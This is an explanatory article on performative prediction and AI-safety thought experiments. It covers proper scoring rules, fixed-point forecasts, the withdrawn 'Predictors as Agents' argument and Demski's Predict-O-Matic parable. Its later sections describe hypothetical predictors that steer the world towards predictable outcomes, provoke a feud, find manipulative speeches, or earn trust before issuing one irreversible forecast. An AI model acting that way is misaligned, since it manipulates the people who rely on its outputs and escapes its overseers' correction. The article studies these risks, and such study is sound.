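# Thought experiments in which an idealized predictor learns to steer the world

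## How can a forecast change what it forecasts?

Several thought experiments in AI safety research concern a *predictor*, a machine that only outputs forecasts and is trained only for accuracy. Nobody gives it a goal for what should happen in the world. According to these thought experiments, it could still come to favour forecasts that make themselves true. It would then behave like an agent, choosing forecasts for their effects.

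The argument matters because some researchers have proposed pure prediction as a safe design for advanced AI. They call an AI system meant only to answer questions, not to act, an *oracle*. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) explains that an oracle pursues no goals of its own, so it might be safer than a system that does, and it would still be useful. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes the same hope. Both papers also describe the difficulty that people read forecasts and act on them, which makes the forecast one of the causes of the event.

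Economists and sociologists were arguing a century ago about how forecasts can change what they forecast. Stating the problem requires a way of grading forecasts and a description of how the world responds to them, but no assumptions about what goes on inside the forecaster.

### Grading a forecast

A *scoring rule* takes a probability forecast and the actual outcome and returns a number, with higher numbers better. The obvious rule, which scores a forecaster by the probability she gave to what happened, rewards exaggeration. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is 70%. She expects to score 0.58 on average if she reports 70% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but 0.70 if she reports 100%.

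Under a *proper* scoring rule, honest reporting does at least as well on average as any other report; under a *strictly* proper one it does better than every other report. Write p for the reported probabilities, q for the probabilities the forecaster believes, and S(p, q) for the score she expects. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q. Two strictly proper rules recur throughout the literature:

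- The logarithmic rule, S(p, i) = log pᵢ, pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome i that occurred.
- The quadratic rule, S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − (p₁² + … + pₙ²), pays twice that probability, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast.

Under the quadratic rule, the rain forecaster expects a score of 0.58 if she reports 70% and only 0.40 if she reports 100%. For an event with two outcomes, misreporting lowers her expected score by 2(p − q)², so a small lie lowers it much less than a large one. The logarithmic rule is harsher at the extremes, since a forecast of 100% followed by a dry day scores minus infinity. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, the logarithmic rule with its sign reversed is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models.

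The definition compares different reports p against the same q, so it assumes that the report doesn't affect q. This assumption is harmless for rain, because a forecast doesn't change the weather. If announcing a different p would change q, the forecaster faces a different comparison, and the guarantee of honesty no longer holds.

### Forecasts that move the odds

A *reaction function*, f(p), gives the true probability that an event happens once the forecaster has announced probability p. For rain, f is flat, because the announcement does not affect the weather. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguishes private predictions, which are not disclosed and so have no effect, from public ones, which can change events.

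Announcing a forecast can make the forecast outcome more likely (a *self-confirming* forecast) or less likely (a *self-defeating* one), depending on how people respond. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. If a model forecasts that a patient will probably die, the doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. But the hospital may arrange follow-up care for a discharged patient who is forecast to probably return within weeks, and so keep the patient at home. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sorts people into "trackers", who do what they expect everyone else to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors near a bank run are trackers, while drivers choosing a road are hermits, so they crowd onto a road when light traffic is forecast.

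*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives two simple models of how the true probability of an event reacts to a forecast. In the *drift* model, the probability moves some fraction α of the way from its undisturbed value towards the forecast. If α is one half and the undisturbed chance is 30%, announcing 90% raises the true chance to 60%. In the *reversion* model, extreme forecasts pull the probability back towards one half, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because newspapers call her victory certain. If her undisturbed chance is 90%, announcing that figure cuts it to about 64% by Chan's formula, so publishing the forecast makes it badly wrong when it would have been right if kept private.

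In the reversion example, however, if the predictor announces about 78%, her true chance becomes 78%. Such a forecast is a *fixed point*: it remains correct after it is announced, so f(p) = p. In the drift example, the only fixed point is 30%, the undisturbed chance. A forecast can therefore strongly influence the outcome even when only one forecast would be correct.

### A bank run with three honest forecasts

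Matters are different in the example that Oesterheld and colleagues use. A newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers consult the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product on the right vanishes at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so those three values are the fixed points. Elsewhere the announced and the true probability differ:

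| Announced probability of a run | True probability after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

An announcement of 30% overstates the danger because most depositors ignore it, while an announcement of 70% slightly understates the danger because it alarms enough people to push the actual risk just above 70%.

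Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as their standard of honesty: a forecast is honest if it matches what the forecaster believes given that it makes this very forecast. All three numbers pass. If the paper prints 10%, nearly everyone leaves their savings where they are, and the remaining risk of a run really is 10%. If it prints 90%, the queue forms, and the risk really is 90%. At 60% the readers are nervous enough to make a run somewhat more likely than not. Imagine a hundred banks of this kind for which the paper printed 10%, and another hundred for which it printed 90%. About ten of the first hundred suffer a run and about ninety of the second, and an auditor comparing forecasts with outcomes finds no fault in either record. (The three are not alike in every respect. A forecaster who keeps revising towards the observed frequency drifts away from 60%, and under the quadratic rule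 the announcement with the best expected score is none of the three.)

The auditor also cannot tell whether a forecast is correct because the paper printed it or would have been correct anyway. Knowing that f(p) = p is not enough to tell, because the answer also depends on the probability of a run had the paper printed nothing. Suppose that was 10%. Printing the 10% forecast then leaves the risk unchanged, while printing the 90% forecast raises it to 90%, yet both forecasts are accurate. The literature uses the term "self-fulfilling" loosely, and Oesterheld and colleagues apply it to every fixed point, including those that only report what was going to happen anyway.

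The sociologist Robert Merton, who popularised the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, used it more narrowly. His definition, quoted in *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024), starts from "a false definition of the situation" that evokes new behaviour, which then makes the false belief true. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) gives a stricter definition for the philosophy of science. A theory is self-fulfilling, relative to a group of agents, if its earlier predictions were false but a later prediction of the same quantity came true, the agents believed the later prediction, that belief explains how they reacted, and their reaction was enough to make it true. A theory is self-defeating if the same conditions hold with true and false exchanged. In Harel's main example, which is an old one, an economist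 with a good record forecasts a wheat glut and a fall in price, the growers believe the forecast and plant less, and the price rises.

Harel compares predictions before and after people come to believe the theory, to avoid asking what would have happened without the announcement, which nobody can observe. Reaction functions face the same measurement problem. The newspaper prints only one number on a given morning, so we have to infer how depositors would have responded to the others. The thought experiments avoid this problem by assuming that f is known. They also count more kinds of influence than Harel does. Harel excludes cases where a forecast comes true without anyone believing it, such as a prediction about the volume of science news that editors reprint only because its author is famous, but the reaction function includes them.

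### Whether a correct public forecast exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that forecasting the economy was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises his reason as being that any forecast published with authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. Morgenstern thought this held for predictions about society in general. Karl Popper later wrote of the "Oedipus effect", named after the king whose family brought a prophecy about by trying to escape it. Heitzig counts both men among the doubters.

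The doubt came from a regress. If the forecaster publishes a figure adjusted for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the adjusted figure, and it is wrong again. In Chan's election example, the chance is 90% if the forecaster announces nothing. Announcing 90% would make it 64%, announcing 64% would make it 87%, announcing 87% would make it 68%, and so on.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in a 1954 paper on prices, and Herbert Simon replied the same year in a paper on elections, where a poll can draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but for a single probability the proof needs only school calculus. In a square with the announced probability along the bottom and the true probability up the side, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Because a true probability must lie between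 0 and 1, the curve of f starts on the left edge at or above the diagonal and ends on the right edge at or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and any point where they meet is a forecast that is still correct after it is announced. In the bank example, the curve starts 0.08 above the diagonal and ends 0.05 below it.

A correct public forecast can exist even if the regress never settles. The philosopher Roger Buck supposed that it had to settle, but Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) corrected him in *Reflexive Prediction*. Their theorem concerns whether a correct public forecast exists, not whether a chain of failed ones converges. Suppose that publishing a forecast p leads to the outcome f(p) = 1 − p. Starting from 90%, the chain alternates between 10% and 90% forever, but a forecast of 50% would be correct. Someone who knows f can solve for that forecast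 and publish it at the first attempt.

Palacio-Vera observes that to know f, the forecaster needs every equation governing the market, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and so may never find the correct figure even if one exists. Harel accepts the theorem's logic but questions its premises, collecting cases in which f is not continuous. In a town of ten voters, a candidate's share can only be a multiple of 10%. Readers round the figures they see, and shoppers respond to $39.99 and $40 as if the gap between them were large. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

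Some of these objections matter less than others for forecasts of probability. The ten voters are not a problem if the forecast is of the *chance* that a candidate wins, because that chance can take any value. If readers round the forecast but otherwise respond smoothly, the remaining error is roughly the size of the rounding. But if their response has a genuine threshold, there may be no correct number to announce. Suppose a levee has an 80% chance of breaching, and the town will reinforce it, cutting the chance to 20%, if and only if the announced risk is 50% or more. Any figure below 50% is then too low, and any figure of 50% or more is too high.

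In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) drops the continuity assumption and offers a partial solution by letting the forecaster randomise. In the levee case, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between announcing 50% and announcing slightly less. The town would then reinforce half the time, the average chance of a breach would be 50%, and the forecasts would match outcomes on any test too coarse to separate the two announcements. The 1954 proofs showed only that a correct forecast exists. Perdomo shows that forecasters can find these randomised predictors efficiently from data, without knowing the reaction function in advance, for a very general class of reactions and for tests chosen beforehand.

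### Learning, steering and the choice among fixed points

Perdomo's paper belongs to a field called *performative prediction*, which he and several colleagues founded in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something by being said, such as "I apologize." Standard machine learning assumes that a model cannot affect the source of its data, but performative prediction lets that source depend on the model in use. For example, if a bank's model rates an applicant as a poor risk, the bank charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

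The field works with two notions of a good model. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best available for the data that arise while it is in use. For a single probability forecast under a strictly proper rule, that is the same thing as a fixed point. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better once each one's effect on the data counts, and the corresponding forecast is the *score-maximising* one. Without feedback the two coincide. With feedback they can come apart, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show why with a piece of bookkeeping. Let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of model θ on data D, let D(θ) be the data that arise when θ is in use, and let φ be the model it replaces. Then

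Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The equation holds because its terms cancel, and it shows two ways a model can get a low loss after deployment, neither of which requires a motive. The model can fit the world as the old model left it (the first term), which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning*. Or it can shift the world towards something easier to fit (the bracket), which they call *steering*.

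A correct predictor can still have a high loss. Perdomo constructs cases in which a predictor matches the true probabilities exactly but explains none of the variation in outcomes, even though other predictors would have made outcomes more predictable. The bank run is a milder case, where a forecast of 60% is as correct as one of 90% but gives the depositors much less information.

Brouwer's theorem also doesn't determine how many fixed points there are. When a higher forecast always lowers the true probability, the curve crosses the diagonal at most once, so a self-defeating forecast never has more than one correct value and may have none, as at the levee. When a higher forecast raises the true probability, the curve can cross several times. Oesterheld and colleagues cite Banach's theorem, the standard result that guarantees a single crossing if any change in the forecast changes the true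 probability by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that change. The bank run breaks this condition around 60%, where each extra percentage point in the published forecast adds about 1.2 points to the real risk.

Harel concludes that self-fulfilling reactions pose no special problem for prediction and can only help it, which is right if the question is whether a correct forecast is possible. Heitzig is concerned that there may be several. He writes that the "trouble is not existence but multiplicity" when a forecast is required to survive its announcement. In his example, a founder asks an oracle about her startup's chances, knowing that investors will read the answer, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if announced. In his view, the oracle could learn to influence the outcome through whatever rule it uses to pick among them. In the newspaper example, accuracy rules out printing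 30% or 70% but allows either 10% or 90%, even though the depositors' bank would probably survive the week under one forecast and probably fail under the other.

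## How do the stories of the steering predictor go?

Two stories from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, online forums where researchers discuss the risks of advanced AI, give reasons why a machine might favour one accurate forecast over another. *Predictors as Agents*, a post by the pseudonymous writer interstice, presents its story as an argument. The author later added a note at the top of the post, withdrawing the main claim and calling the argument wrong. Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is a short piece of fiction in which several people disagree about what a forecasting machine will do. The withdrawn argument is still the better place to start because its author spells out more of the reasoning.

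### A camera in an AI laboratory

Engineers connect a predictor to a video camera in an AI laboratory. The predictor receives the footage and outputs a probability distribution over what the camera will record next. Training brings these forecasts closer to what the camera records, and errors count exponentially less the further ahead the forecast is.

The predictor is part of the laboratory whose future it forecasts, and if its forecasts are good, the staff will want to use them. To evaluate a research direction or a new hire, they could have the model forecast the footage on the assumption that they had gone ahead. Their next actions would then depend on the model's output. According to interstice, a powerful enough system would learn this, and its model of the laboratory would come to include its own predictions. To be accurate, it would have to output a fixed point, which is a prediction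 that still holds after the staff have responded to it.

To show that such forecasts exist, interstice appeals to the theory of *reflective oracles*. A reflective oracle is a mathematical device that answers questions about computer programs, including programs that consult the device itself. It answers some questions at random, which prevents contradictions. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used Brouwer's theorem for the same purpose. According to interstice, the predictor could also *find* a fixed point because it is so powerful.

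A complicated environment will probably have many fixed points, and the predictor will probably score better on some than on others, because some futures are harder to predict. One future may contain more chance events, while another may contain none but take too long to compute, even for a machine far more capable than any person. The predictor may also have all the relevant facts without having worked out what follows from them, which researchers call *logical uncertainty*. The post's central claim is that the predictor will output whichever fixed point gives it the best score, but interstice withdrew this claim after concluding that a model trained to match what it observes would keep giving the rival forecasts in roughly the proportions it started with.

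The main example is a quarrel in the laboratory. Alice and Bob each suspect the other of plotting, and Bob checks the system's forecast about Alice. If it forecasts that she will publicly denounce him, he takes this as confirmation and spreads rumours about her, and she then denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him on an important issue, he decides he was wrong about her and tries to make peace, and she then supports him. Either forecast comes true, and interstice expects the system to output whichever is simpler to predict.

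For example, suppose that a denunciation follows 95% of the time when the system gives it a 95% chance, and that support follows 80% of the time when the system gives it an 80% chance. Under the quadratic rule, the expected score is 0.905 for forecasting a denunciation and 0.68 for forecasting support. A system that picked the forecast with the better score would therefore start the feud, because the score doesn't account for the damage to Alice and Bob's relationship.

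In the post's extreme example, a vastly superhuman predictor might find a speech that makes listeners repeat it and then kill themselves, or act in some other very predictable way. A forecast that someone will give the speech would show its text to the staff. The author admits that such a speech may not exist. The broader point is that there are probably very many fixed points, and searching through so many for the best score can turn up extreme results.

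A similar problem can arise even if nobody reads the forecasts. Some AI systems combine a predictive model with a policy network, which picks actions to achieve a separate objective. The policy network relies on the forecasts, so they influence what the predictive model later observes. interstice suggests that the predictive model could steer the system towards situations that are easy to forecast, even where these are worse by the policy network's objective. The author thinks this counts somewhat against the *orthogonality thesis*, the view that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The forecasts limit how well the policy network can pursue its objective, and they come from a model trained for a different one.

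### The parable of the Predict-O-Matic

Several characters in Demski's parable argue about the machine, and he has not endorsed any one of them. Readers drew different lessons from the parable. In *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* (2020), Nuño Sempere describes a forecasting system that its makers set up to maximise accuracy but that interferes with the world in ways they did not intend, and he identifies four problems.

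Two of them match the laboratory story. The machine's answers shape events, because share prices follow its forecasts and many people vote according to them. The machine may also push the world towards whatever is easy to forecast. One character thinks of the boot stamping on a human face in Orwell's *1984*, and reflects that this could happen without malice, because it would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". Sempere's historical parallel is permanent surnames, which states promoted partly because they made people easier to count, tax and conscript.

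Readers found one remark by the parable's engineer harder to interpret. John Maxwell (2019) quotes it in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*: "The answer to a question isn't really separate from the expected observation." In the bank example, the engineer's account is that the machine stores only the chance of a run, with no separate record of the figure it is about to print, and answers a question by reading that number off. If so, asking how probable the observation is *given the prediction* amounts to asking how probable an event is given that same event, and the answer is always one. Demski confirmed in a comment that he meant "given" in the ordinary sense of conditional probability.

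Some readers took this to suggest that the machine should test each answer against the answer's own effects before giving it. Maxwell concluded that no such test would happen by default, since the machine cannot use its answer as an input while it is still working the answer out. He gives the example of a stock analyst who believes that Acme Corp is overvalued. Before publishing, she notices that her column would make investors sell until the shares were no longer overvalued, so she drops it and looks for one that would still be true after people had read it. Maxwell argues that a machine would do this extra search only if somebody built it in.

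The parable's mathematician doubts that the machine will reach a self-fulfilling forecast, and hints that a learning algorithm may cycle or wander forever. In the levee town, for instance, every correction to the announced risk could make the town reverse its decision, which would make the new figure wrong too. Demski adds that a system that doesn't search for fixed points still has to output something in such situations. Whether its answers settle depends on the learning algorithm and the situation.

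The remaining two problems on Sempere's list involve rivalry. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a trader who can influence events has a reason to bet on something unlikely and then make it happen. Sempere calls this a market for entropy. The parable's examples include assassination and a boss who bets against his own firm and then ruins it. Sempere treats this as the opposite of the push towards a dull world, because the trader profits from surprising everyone else.

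In the parable, this rivalry takes place inside the machine, where strategies compete for influence over the output as traders compete for money. A strategy could gain influence by making forecasts that come true and that its competitors could not have made. In the passage that Sempere quotes, the narrator addresses "a large cluster of connections which thinks strategically". The learning algorithm keeps this cluster because the useful information it produces outweighs the errors it introduces when it distorts forecasts for other purposes.

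### The argument in six steps

Behind the details, the two stories share most of an argument. It goes as follows.

1. *Influence.* People read the forecast and act on it, which changes what happens.
2. *Feedback.* Developers train the predictor on the changed outcomes. This is *feedback training*, as opposed to *offline training* on recorded data that the predictor's outputs cannot change.
3. *Self-modelling.* The predictor's picture of the world comes to represent the effect of its own forecast.
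4. *Self-consistency.* The predictor gives forecasts that stay true once announced, which is to say fixed points.
5. *Selection.* Where there are several fixed points, the predictor gives the one with the best expected score.
6. *Steering.* Over many forecasts, repeated selection pushes the world towards states in which the predictor scores well, as the pursuit of a goal would.

These claims differ in kind. Anyone with access to the developers' procedures and the readers' habits could check the claims about influence and feedback. The claim about self-modelling concerns the predictor's internals, while those about self-consistency and selection concern its outputs. Whether the predictor steers depends partly on how we describe it, because we have to decide when a pattern of outputs is worth comparing to a goal.

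In the newspaper example, the system's forecast can influence the bank because depositors read the paper. Feedback requires the developers to record whether the run happened and train the system on the result. With self-modelling, the system's prediction accounts for the line of depositors that its own headline would cause. Self-consistency, the requirement that a forecast still be accurate once published, then narrows the possible forecasts to 10%, 60% and 90%.

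Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.52, while honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both have 0.82. Selection on this score therefore eliminates the 60% forecast but does not favour either a quiet week or a probable run. If panic were slightly more reliable, so that the highest fixed point were 95% instead of 90%, the expected score there would be 0.905 and selection would favour the run.

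None of the six steps requires the predictor to plan across questions. It could pick the best fixed point for the bank today and for an election tomorrow, without giving up accuracy on one to improve the other. Researchers call it *myopia* when a predictor chooses each forecast only for that forecast's own accuracy.

### What each story states and leaves out

The table sets the two stories against the steps, with the parable as its readers describe it.

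| Step | Laboratory story | Parable |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Staff consult forecasts about research and hiring | Share prices and votes follow the forecasts |
| Feedback | The camera supplies new footage; whether training continues once staff read the forecasts is unstated | Unclear; readers assume different kinds of training |
| Self-modelling | Expected of any powerful enough system | The engineer's remark bears on it, and readers dispute what follows |
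| Self-consistency | Necessary for accuracy, by the author's account | The mathematician doubts it |
| Selection | The central claim, now withdrawn | Implied by the thought about the boot |
| Steering | The feud and the speech | A push towards a predictable world, and separately a strategic cluster inside the machine |

The laboratory story has a gap at feedback. The predictor learns from a live camera, so the footage would eventually show people reacting to its forecasts if training continued after they saw them. The developers might finish training before anyone is allowed to see a forecast, and interstice does not say that they continue afterwards. Nor does interstice say how quickly errors lose weight as forecasts reach further ahead. If Alice takes a month to denounce Bob, the denunciation affects the training only if errors a month ahead still count.

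The same gap in the parable led two readers to misunderstand each other. Lukas Finnveden argued in the comments on Maxwell's post that training would favour models that find fixed points. Maxwell disagreed, and after several exchanges it turned out that Finnveden was imagining a machine that learns from what happens after each forecast, while Maxwell was imagining one trained on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes.

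The account of selection has a different gap. The laboratory story gives good reasons why some fixed points would score better than others, but hardly any reason why training would produce a predictor that compares them. Even if the forecast at one fixed point would score better, some process still has to make the predictor favour it.

The stories also leave open which outcome should count as a failure. Maxwell offered $100 for a crisp account of what could go wrong with his "dualist" version of the machine, which gives itself no special place in its picture of the world. Demski replied that "going wrong" could mean several things. The machine might tend to make self-fulfilling forecasts without picking those that lower its error. It might pick them strategically on each question while remaining myopic. It might accept more error on single questions to lower its error in the long run, or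 manipulate the world towards some end unrelated to accuracy. He also mentioned self-fulfilling forecasts that upset what society has already settled on, such as the value of money, which holds partly because everyone expects it to.

The mere tendency needs no selection. The full six-step argument describes the strategic but myopic machine. The long-run strategist goes beyond that argument because it is not myopic.

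### Routes that skip a step

The six steps are the common route to a steering predictor, but several writers describe shorter ones. The oldest, from Herbert Simon's 1954 paper on elections, which Sempere quotes, involves a pollster instead of a machine. Publishing a forecast can influence the vote, and more than one figure may prove correct once published. Simon's paper says that at least one of these figures always leaves the winner unchanged, but others may defeat the candidate who would have won if the pollster had published nothing. This depends only on influence and self-consistency, so a pollster who chose among the correct figures by drawing lots could still change who governs.

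Demski gives an example that needs neither self-modelling nor selection by the machine. A person often asks the machine what she is going to do, and she tends to do what it predicts if she can see how. The early forecasts are ordinary, but following them makes her behaviour slightly more regular. The machine learns the new regularities, especially the forecasts that worked best as suggestions, and her behaviour becomes more regular still. No part of the machine searches for fixed points. Demski describes the optimisation as something the machine and the person carry out together. He adds that the distinction between this and optimisation by the machine alone is blurry, because a machine that could predict some of this process would jump ahead to where it leads.

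Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on the same post, offers a small mathematical model with the same two steps missing. In each round, the machine announces one of two outcomes, A or B. If it announces A, A happens with probability 99%, and if it announces B, B is certain to happen. The machine does not model its own influence. It assumes that A has some fixed chance of happening in every round, estimates that chance from the record, and announces A with the estimated probability and B otherwise.

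If the machine currently announces B half the time, B happens in all of those rounds and in 1% of the others, or 50.5% of the time overall. The machine then raises its estimate for B a little and announces B a little more often, which makes B more frequent again. The same happens at every level below 100%. If the machine announces B 90% of the time, for example, B happens 90.1% of the time. The machine never compares two scores, but Kosoy sketches a proof that it still reaches the perfectly predictable outcome, in which it always announces B, provided that it did not rule out any range of values at the start.

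The story doesn't need feedback training either. In his follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), Maxwell imagines operators who repeatedly ask the machine the same question. Each time, the machine receives new data that include its previous answer, and it forecasts how people will respond to that answer. The operators keep getting different figures until eventually the figure stops changing.

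At the bank, a first answer of 30% would lead to 25%, then about 20%, and eventually 10%, while a first answer of 70% would lead to 72%, then 74%, and eventually 90%. The depositors' future depends on whether the first answer is above or below 60%. The machine isn't trained between questions, and it can treat its previous answer like any other item in the news. Maxwell notes that two machines with no representation of themselves could reach a fixed point in the same way if each received the other's forecasts.

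A predictor could also make forecasts that aren't self-consistent. The argument supposes that the predictor first narrows its options to fixed points and then picks the best one, but a system that maximises its expected score has no reason to narrow them first. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* repeats Oesterheld and colleagues' result that an oracle maximising a strictly proper scoring rule may misreport its beliefs even where an honest fixed point exists. Such a predictor would influence the world through slightly false forecasts.

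The strategic cluster in Demski's parable departs furthest from the six steps, since its aims may have nothing to do with the score. Kosoy describes a similar possibility for a machine that weighs many hypotheses about the world, some of which might be intelligent agents with their own goals. Such an agent could predict correctly for a long time, gaining weight with each success, and then issue one forecast designed to have irreversible consequences. The machine would lower the agent's weight if that forecast turned out false, though possibly too late to matter, and would raise it if the forecast was self-fulfilling.

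## Is a predictor ever trained on outcomes its own forecasts changed?

Experiments support the influence step of the argument, since people change their behaviour in response to a machine's predictions. Cases of feedback, in which developers trained a predictor on the changed behaviour, are much harder to find. The forecasting models that researchers described in 2025 and 2026 learned almost entirely from events that were over before training began.

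### How people respond to a machine's predictions

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,305 people, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a classic puzzle in decision theory. A participant sees two boxes and may take both or only Box B. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI system has predicted that she will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. She learns the prediction only after choosing, and her choice can't change what is in the boxes, so taking both always pays $1 more than taking only Box B.

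Someone who trusts the machine may still leave the dollar behind, reasoning that people who take only Box B find $3 in it. In the first experiment, 41 of 100 participants took only Box B when they believed an AI system had made a prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had supposedly filled the box. The gap was wider in the second experiment, at over 40% compared with about 15%. In a third, which used everyday stories such as a company predicting whether a job candidate will interview elsewhere, predictions by a human expert had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by an AI. No algorithm predicted anything in any of the experiments, so these effects came from what people believed about the predictor.

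The argument needs a stronger influence than this, because a forecast can make itself true only if the outcome depends on which forecast the predictor gives. The participants did not know what the machine had predicted when they chose, so the content of the prediction could not have affected their choices. The presence of a predictor raised the whole reaction function but left it flat.

The fourth experiment comes closer. Naito and Shirado had 201 people play five rounds, and after each round they showed every player the AI's prediction, her choice and her winnings. The prediction was always "one box" for 100 of the players and always "both boxes" for the other 101. Nobody told them that it would never change. Among players who always saw "one box", the share who took one box stayed about the same. Among those who always saw "both boxes", that share fell, and 69.4% took both boxes in the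 last round. Across all players, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, although the predictions never changed. The players did not notice any improvement. On average they thought the AI would match their choice about 58% of the time, and this estimate stayed level.

Naito and Shirado describe the pattern as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. But players may have learned from experience to take both boxes, which is a simpler explanation than faith in the machine. If the prediction is always "both boxes", Box B is always empty, and a few rounds of winning nothing by taking only Box B would teach most people to take both. The prediction would then affect their choices whether or not they believed it, like the poor credit rating that makes a borrower more likely to default. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because no group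 of players faced the same run of empty boxes without a prediction.

Either explanation is enough for the influence step, which requires only that different predictions lead to different behaviour. The experiment used two fixed answers instead of a predictor, so it shows nothing about how a predictor learns, but it does show what kind of record a learning system might receive. In the last round, "both boxes" was correct for 69.4% of the players who had been getting that prediction, while "one box" was correct for only about half of those who had been getting it. Developers who kept the policy with the better record would keep "both boxes", and might conclude that it was good at predicting people when it had partly caused the behaviour it predicted.

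### Offline training and feedback training

The feedback step holds only if developers train the predictor on outcomes that its own forecasts changed. When Finnveden and Maxwell argued about the Predict-O-Matic, Finnveden assumed feedback training and Maxwell assumed offline training, and each had a good case for his own set-up.

Finnveden reasoned that training discards models whose predictions fail, so it would keep a model that found fixed points if one arose. Maxwell replied that training can respond only to what is in the data. Past data might include the machine's own false forecasts, from which it could learn that its forecasts tend to fail. But Maxwell thought this would help little with a new question, because the machine still would not know its own answer in advance.

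In the bank example, the effect of training depends on whether depositors saw the forecasts being graded. Suppose the developers train the predictor offline on weeks before the newspaper printed any forecasts, and a run happened in 10% of those weeks. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast of 10% scores 0.82 on average and a forecast of 90% scores −0.46, so training would strongly favour 10%. Now suppose the paper prints every forecast and the developers grade it by what the depositors do next. A forecast of 90% then scores as well as one of 10%, because both are fixed points.

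Offline training scores a forecast p by S(p, q), where q is the outcome probability fixed by the record. Feedback training scores it by S(p, f(p)), where the outcome probability f(p) depends on the forecast. Finnveden observed that a question has exactly one correct answer under offline training but may have any number under feedback training.

He also pointed out that developers could move from one to the other without noticing. They might believe that they are doing ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns to match labelled examples, and simply collect the labels from the news as events unfold. But if people act on the forecasts in the meantime, the labels depend partly on the forecasts. The procedure then has more in common with reinforcement learning, in which a system takes actions and receives rewards according to the results. Maxwell accepted this and said that he had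 been thinking of supervised learning. (Whether a given update rule would push the predictor towards self-confirming forecasts once this dependence exists is a separate question.)

Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, makes a similar distinction based on when the answer becomes fixed. He calls a guess about something that has already happened but the system has not yet seen, such as the answer at the back of a textbook, a *postdiction*. Because the answer is fixed before the system guesses, no guess can be self-fulfilling.

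Byrnes's example of predictive learning is a passenger who boards a train at 8:00 and predicts that it will arrive early. When it arrives late, she reviews what she knew and thought at 8:00 and works out what she should have concluded. Byrnes thinks that people rarely learn this way, because hindsight interferes, and that machine learning rarely does either. A system trained on postdiction can still become good at predicting the future, because the patterns it learns from past data often continue to hold.

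In postdiction, a guess can't affect its own answer unless the system tampers with the stored data. Forecasts of future events can also have no effect on their outcomes. A forecaster doesn't change tomorrow's weather by predicting it, and a forecast about a bank doesn't affect the bank if it stays in a locked drawer until the week is over. Matt MacDermott wrote in an online comment that the incentive towards self-fulfilling prophecies arises when people read a forecast, act on it, and then update the model according to whether it came true. The incentive does not arise if nobody looks at the forecasts intended for training until the events have resolved. Some proposed designs for safe oracles rely on hiding forecasts in this way.

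### Text that earlier forecasts have shaped

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a large body of recorded text. Byrnes uses GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as his main example of postdiction. The training procedure hides the next word from the model, but somebody probably wrote it years earlier. This training is offline because the model's predictions don't change the recorded text. If an archived article reports that a bank survived, that won't change whatever probability the model gives to the word "failed".

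Postdiction prevents a guess from changing its own answer, but it doesn't prevent the guess from changing data that arrive later. Byrnes illustrates this with a system that learns from a stock ticker, guessing each price as it comes in, while people secretly watch its guesses. If the system keeps guessing that a share will rise, the watchers decide that the share is undervalued and buy it, which pushes up the later prices that the system learns from. If it keeps guessing that the share will fall, they do nothing, because they dislike betting on falling prices. Guesses of a rise therefore turn out wrong less often than guesses of a fall, and the system gradually stops predicting falls.

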